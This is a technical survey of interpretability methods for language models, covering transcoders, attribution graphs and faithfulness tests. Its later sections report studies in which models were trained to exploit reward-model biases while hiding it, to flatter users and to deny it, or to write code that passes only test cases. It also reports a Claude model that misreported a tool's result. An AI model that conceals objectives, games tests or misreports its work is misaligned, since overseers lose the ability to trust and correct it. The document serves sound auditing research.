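Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. For example, a noisy copy at (0.5, 0.5) is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the word "horizontal" indicates that the original was (1, 0). Training now rewards text that narrows the possibilities.

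| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a real improvement with little loss of usefulness, but most claims still lack support in the text. The new reward makes invented claims less common without penalising them directly.

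In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) present a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B that reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model also judges the descriptions, rewarding claims that the text confirms and penalising those it contradicts. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Using the judge throughout training had made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong. The judge can't check claims about Qwen3-8B's own processing, so their accuracy remains uncertain.

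Other tests were closer to an auditor's work. In one, Qwen3-8B was asked to name a writer's native language, the period of a book or the age group of a blogger. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the descriptions revealed knowledge it did not normally report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Someone who only wants to know about the writer can therefore ask a stronger model; the autoencoder is needed only to learn what Qwen represents.

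In another test, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of the changes helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

Longer training did not reliably help either. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve mathematics problems without writing out its steps. Bazzani and Mossing think that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help rebuild the activation. Developers who train these systems for audits should therefore use audit-like tests to decide when to stop.

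## Tracing how one representation leads to the next

Features, words and sentences describe an activation at one point in the network. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers also have to work out how each activation leads to the next and which activations affect the answer.

### Copying part of an activation between runs

Activation patching uses two inputs with different outputs. A researcher runs the model on both, copies part of an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the remaining layers finish. The result is

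$$\text{share moved} = \frac{\text{patched output} - \text{second output}}{\text{first output} - \text{second output}}.$$

The loan applicant with three missed payments, one child and two months of savings has the activation (4, 2, 2) and a risk score of 4. A second applicant with one missed payment, no children and four months of savings would have the activation (1, 1, 4) and a score of −2, which is 6 points lower.

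| Copied into the second run | Activation | Score | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (4, 1, 4) | 1 | 50% |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 2, 4) | −1 | 17% |
| Neuron 3 (savings) | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 33% |
| Amount along the missed-payments direction | (3, 3, 4) | 2 | 67% |
| Amount along the children direction | (2, 0, 4) | −2 | 0% |

Copying neuron 1 carries over information about the first applicant's child as well as the two extra missed payments, but not the part of neuron 2 that cancels the child's effect. Neuron 1 therefore seems to matter three times as much as neuron 2. Copying along the directions instead separates the child from the missed payments, and the child then has no effect. A patch on a whole neuron or layer shows that it contains something that matters, but doesn't identify what that is.

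The three neurons' shares add up to 100 percent only because this network is linear. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two neurons' values, and both neurons are 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Copying either neuron's 1 into the second run raises the output from 0 to 1, which is the whole difference between the runs. Copying either neuron's 0 into the first run changes nothing, because the other neuron is still 1 and acts as a backup. Researchers can detect such backups by patching in both directions and checking whether the shares add up to 100 percent.

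Language models seem to have backups too. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word position to another. To change one behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads. When they stopped the other heads from reacting, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the disabled ones.

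Each patch also requires another run of the model. Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, but this assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activations, so they need to check the largest estimates with real patches.

### Transcoders

Patching tests one connection at a time and doesn't describe what happens between two activations. A transcoder does, by imitating an MLP block. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the block's input $x$ and predicts its output $y$:

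$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

Training penalises the error $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ as well as the number and strength of active features. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the output, in proportion to its activation. Researchers can therefore calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one, which is hard to do with the block's original neurons.

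*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

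A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, gives a shorter explanation than separate transcoders for each layer. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy pairing Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with Denmark, the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. But the longer explanation showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the shorter one leaves this out. If the original model works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about it. A user can look for such differences by building both explanations for the same prompt.

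Transcoders also require a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on a high-end processor. They note that researchers can still learn something by using the model's own neurons instead.

### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder gives a replacement model that keeps the original's attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, the replacement is a poor substitute for the original, partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

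To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things, which they then hold fixed:

- the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head reads from each earlier position
- the scale factors that the model uses to normalise its activations
- an error term for each MLP output, equal to the part that the transcoders missed

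The local model's output now matches the original's exactly, but only by construction, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

The error terms are correct only for the recorded run. Suppose an MLP block outputs 10 and the transcoders reconstruct 8.5, so the error term is 1.5. If a researcher then suppresses an earlier feature, the block's real output might fall to 6 and the reconstruction to 5. The local model would still add 1.5 and get 6.5 instead of 6.

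### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

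Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.
2. Calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along every path and adding up the paths. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 60 percent of the input to "Texas", that path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.3 on "say Austin".
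3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 percent of the total, then prune the remaining edges in a similar way.

If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over all paths is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

The next table shows how much is lost this way for a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Error terms and pruned nodes both lower it.

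| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are simpler still, because researchers group related features by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. Grouping is often necessary. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. But they did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. A reader who sees only a six-box diagram should look for the completeness score and the full graph behind it.

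### Gaps in the graph

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. In a typical graph from the 18-layer model, for a sentence about contacting a patent examiner, 61 percent of the influence on the answer came from words in the prompt and the other 39 percent from error nodes. In a much worse case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

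Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Given a passage that mentioned visiting Aunt Sally and ended at a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued with "Sally". The graph attributed this to the earlier "Sally". A direct edge like this, from an earlier copy of the answer to the output, is a sign that the graph has left out how the model picked that word.

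Kamath and colleagues filled in much of this gap in July 2025. A head's attention score, which determines how strongly it reads from a position, depends on the activations at both positions. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position that receives the information, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the position it comes from, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. For the second "Aunt", an important pair consisted of features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers removed that feature from "Sally" in the relevant heads' attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

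To do this, they switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders. The steps through MLP blocks are therefore no longer linear, and the graph may apply only to the exact prompt. The sum also accounts for only one position's score, but the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with all the others. Another group, OpenMOSS, kept the transcoders and replaced the attention layers with readable parts too. Neuronpedia lets users draw the resulting graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

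Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features by default. Comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, revealed them.

### Testing the graph on the original model

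Because the graph describes a replacement model, it provides only hypotheses about the original. Researchers test them by changing features in the original and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which separate routes for "Texas" and "say a capital" meet at "say Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", as the graph predicted. The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin are only part of the explanation.

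An addition problem gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph had one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The separate routes appear to be real, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

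Some agreement between these tests and the graph is guaranteed, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed and set the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. A feature's direct effect on the next feature therefore had to match the graph, and only later effects, including those on the model's answer, could show that the graph was wrong. The researchers also had some freedom in designing the tests. They usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

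In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, especially in size. A claim about two neighbouring features therefore deserves more confidence than one about a chain of features across the whole network.

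Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples come from these successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Users should expect to try several prompts for each useful result. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) makes this easier by providing an open library for drawing graphs and running interventions. Its developers tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

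### Why Claude reported 491

During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the system card Anthropic released with the model, an initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether Claude meant to deceive the user.

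They drew an attribution graph using the approach that Kamath and colleagues developed, since the important question was where the model had looked for its answer. The graph showed two competing routes:

- On the tool's result, a feature for numbers ending in 92 promoted the answer 492.
- On the user's question, a feature for numbers ending in 91 promoted the answer 491. Claude had worked out this answer while reading the question, before it called the tool.

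The second route dominated because Claude attended more strongly to its earlier answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached the same hypothesis from written descriptions of the activations before they consulted the graph.

The timing of the deception features also fits this account. They appeared only after Claude had given the wrong report, as did the mentions of deception in the descriptions. When the researchers had Claude write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The system card concludes that Claude did not insert 491 in order to deceive, but afterwards registered that its report was misleading.

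This explanation is plausible and more specific than anything the deception features alone could have provided. But neither account reports an intervention on the two routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first route adds 3 points to the score for 492 and the second adds 5 to the score for 491. If the graph is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature on the question should make Claude report 492. If Claude still reported 491, that would show that the graph leaves out something important. The claim that Claude had no deceptive intent is harder to test, because a feature for such an intent could be missing from the dictionary or be part of an error node.

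A simpler experiment could test the main claim without a graph. If Claude overrode the tool because it already had an answer, it should report the tool's number more often on problems too hard to solve while reading.

### Breaking up the weights

Transcoders describe a computation using parts that the original model does not contain. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simpler pieces. In the loan network, the matrix that turns the three inputs into three neurons is a sum of three pieces:

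$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}(1,0,0) + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}(0,1,0) + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(0,0,1).$$

Each piece reads one input and writes along one direction. Deleting the second piece, which reads the number of children, leaves every applicant's risk score unchanged, so the piece is unnecessary.

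A matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the pieces so that they add up to nearly the original weights and as few as possible are necessary for any one token. A second network learns to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1. Training then weakens the unimportant pieces in many combinations, including ones an optimiser selects to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output.

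Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, deleting either one alone changes the score, but deleting both does not. A method that only deleted both together would wrongly classify them as unused.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same performance.

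| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Someone who reads only the important pieces is therefore studying a clearly worse model. The decomposition also fails when an attack searches long enough for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of searching, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the pieces in that combination were far from irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not survive every such attack, but it is unclear how much it should survive.

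In the main comparison, parameter decomposition reconstructed the model's behaviour better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, whichever of three ways was used to count them. However, parameter decomposition was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the training objectives were matched, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though it still depended less on its training objective. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the standard transcoders' features.

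The method seems to have two advantages. When the number of pieces available increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every feature they were given and split broad concepts into narrower ones. The method also works on attention layers. In one layer, a pair of pieces spread across several heads produced much of the attention to the previous word, which had seemed to come from a single head. Deleting one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while deleting most other pieces had little effect. So far, though, the evidence comes from models far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

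### Tracing without a second model

Both transcoders and parameter decomposition rely on extra trained components, which people have to understand and check. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) avoids this by calculating how much each MLP neuron and attention channel adds to the score of the predicted token. By the usual count, which uses absolute values, a single prediction in the models Oskin studied depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components. Much of what these components contribute cancels out. When Oskin measured contributions against the net score instead, 53 components accounted for 90 percent of a typical prediction in his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small.

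When contributions are divided by the net score, a few components can easily account for all of it. If three components contribute 5, 3 and −7, the net score is 1, and the first component alone exceeds it. Oskin's ablations are better evidence. He kept eight components at the position of the prediction and set all the others there to zero, and the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never produced that result in 115 predictions.

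The rest of the network still ran normally at earlier positions, so the eight components explain only the last part of the computation. A prediction traced all the way back draws on 1 to 3 percent of the model, which is probably thousands of components in a model with billions of parameters.

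## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation should predict what happens when something changes, so developers can test surrogates, probes, feature labels, written descriptions and circuit diagrams in the same way.

1. Write down what the explanation implies about a change that nobody has made yet, and how close the prediction has to be.
2. Make the same prediction by some trivial means, such as assuming that nothing will change.
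3. Make the change, and compare the result with both predictions.
4. Repeat the test on kinds of data that nobody used to build the explanation.

| Explanation | What it implies | Trivial comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | Changing an input shifts the score by a stated amount | Predict no change |
| Probe, if the model uses the concept | Removing the probe's direction harms the output | Remove a random direction |
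| Feature with a label | Strengthening the feature pushes the output towards the label | Strengthen a random direction |
| Description of an activation | Editing a claim changes the answer to match | Describe the prompt without the activation |
| Circuit diagram | Suppressing one part weakens the parts that depend on it | Suppress a part outside the diagram |

The prediction has to come first because people can reinterpret a vague explanation to fit almost any result.

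### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues state two conditions for the third step. Agreement means that the predicted change in the output is close to the observed one:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the explanation implies and $\xi$ is the tolerance. Validity means that the model's training prepared it for this kind of change. An explanation is therefore faithful only for a particular set of changes and a particular tolerance.

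The lender's black box gave risk scores of 30, 25, 20, 30 and 40 for loans of 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000. For an applicant who wants 5,000, the narrow local surrogate lowers the score by 5 points for each extra thousand borrowed.

| New loan size | Predicted change | Observed change | Surrogate's error | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6,000 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
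| 7,000 | −10 | +5 | 15 | 5 |
| 8,000 | −15 | +15 | 30 | 15 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, the surrogate passes for changes of 1,000 and fails for larger ones. At 7,000 and 8,000, it does worse than assuming that loan size has no effect.

In the earlier house-price example, the mansions that SHAP priced like cottages fail the validity condition. Blanking out a word in a language model's input can cause the same problem. Madsen and colleagues avoid it by training Steerling-8B on text with randomly masked words, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data. They accept edits to a concept if the values stay within the range seen in normal use or if the model was trained on such values. The circuit experiments that pushed features to negative values would probably not meet that standard.

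They argue that post-hoc methods can't guarantee both conditions for a model trained in the standard way. A gradient, for example, measures the effect of a tiny change, while users usually care about a large one. This criticism is fair, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean every explanation fails, and developers can measure agreement on any model they can run.

Tests should also include strange inputs if real users will send them, because the explanation should predict the model's behaviour on those too. The validity condition only rules out using strange inputs as evidence of how the model behaves on ordinary ones.

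An explanation's labels can be inaccurate even when its predictions match the model's behaviour perfectly. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of labels as a separate condition. They give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation might predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the label omits gender.

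### Randomising the network

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of drawing these maps on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

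Maps based on plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation. A developer could not use either of these guided methods to find out what is wrong with a network, because a broken network would get nearly the same map as a working one.

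With two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps, so someone who looked only at the outline would have noticed little change. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A handwritten digit on a black background shows how the product can preserve an outline. The background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

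Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. The researchers' analysis of a one-layer network suggests that this happens because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge but stays the same across a uniform area.

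*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

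Both results can be right. Guided Backpropagation may carry some information about which object mattered, even if most of what a viewer sees in its map of an ordinary photograph would appear without any training. Developers should run the test on images like the ones they want to explain. They should use it only to reject methods, because a map can change when the weights do and still highlight the wrong pixels. Similar controls are useful for other methods, as random labels showed for probes and random dictionaries showed for sparse autoencoders.

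### Simplifications that fail on new data

An explanation that passes every test on familiar data can still fail on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer language models on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

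The researchers then simplified the activations that determine where the second layer attends. In one version they kept only the few directions with the most variance, a common way to make activations easy to plot. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions on new sequences whose nesting pattern had occurred in training. When the pattern was new, the original model was still almost perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

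The simplified activations seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. In the sequence `( [ { } ]`, the next closing bracket should match the round one, at depth 1. A model that uses the most recent opening bracket at any odd depth would choose the curly one, at depth 3. This shortcut always works in sequences with only two levels, so a test on such sequences could not reveal the problem.

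A simplified model can also make the original look more reliable than it is. Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in the Java code did not increase the number of changed predictions. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one head that seems to copy names, the model kept 75 percent of its correct predictions of repeated names in Java,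 but as few as 61 percent in another language.

One likely cause is that the researchers chose the directions using 1,000 training sequences, which contained no examples of the new patterns. Adding such examples might help, but a feature can matter a great deal and still account for little variance. For example, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network still identified an easy feature perfectly with only two directions left, but needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance.

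These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps. An auditor should therefore test an explanation, like a probe, in each new setting before relying on it there.

### Contests with implanted behaviours

Researchers also test whether explanations help people discover something true about a model. In an auditing contest, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it, so the right answer is known. In a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective.

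Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same problem. Their target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on text about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

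Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining text, the natural language autoencoder added nothing, because a query such as "reward model" found the fictional study almost at once.

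A single target model can't show how well a tool works in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, all built from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. All were then trained not to confess to it, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

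An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per target with each tool. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or alter activations, compared with chat alone.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
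| Conversations | Imitation | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Stricter method | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter method | Fell by 3.8 points |

The gain in the first row included some clear successes. For example, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two tools that did not use the activations succeeded in 15.

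Those two tools belong to a group in which a second language model writes many varied prompts for the target. The agent might then see how the target continues raw text, what message it predicts from the user or how it finishes a reply someone else has begun. Across all 56 targets, these tools succeeded in 52 to 58 percent of runs, compared with 35.5 percent for chat alone. An auditor should probably try them before looking at activations.

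Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering the targets towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent as agents followed false leads.

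The targets may also be unusually easy to study through their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had implanted in the model. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to mostly real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find what causes it.

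In one case, a user gave the language model Gemma-3-27B code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, leaving the calculation unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims were plausible, since the investigating model had selected each edit as worth trying. They filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, which left 1,294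 claims about Gemma.

Another language model then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Predictor | Transcript alone | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
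| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions read per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The tools also did not help with a second target, Qwen3-8B.

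The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

Some of these changes were for good reasons. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained no sign that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor moved towards "no", which was correct.

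In another case the descriptions were misleading. Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their outputs describe what is present, while the claims are about causes. The outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they gave the predictor almost no information that it couldn't get from the transcript.

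This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools can succeed in auditing contests. An implanted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is omelettes, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can already read it. Contest agents can also follow up a lead by questioning the target, which Karvonen and colleagues did not allow. But the contrast is smaller than they suggest. They describe the tools as clearly helpful in contests, but in AuditBench the average gain appeared in only one of the four groups of targets.

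The test had to bar predictors from questioning or altering the target, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore does not evaluate steering or activation patching. The three tools also read only activations, so a method that traces circuits or weights might do better. The highest possible score is unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

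A larger limitation is that developers can answer every question in the test without a tool. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, and anyone who can run the target model can check a single edit directly. Explanations of activations are most valuable for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. Failure on the easier questions suggests that a tool would also fail on these harder ones, but the transcript may also contain less of the answer, which would leave more for a tool to add.

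Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether investigators need such tools to form hypotheses. They took the four case studies in the paper that introduced natural language autoencoders, described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. When asked why Claude had reported 491, both models always guessed first that it had already worked out the answer. The faulty translations behind the Russian replies were harder to guess, and Opus 4.5 named them first in only 3 of 10 attempts.

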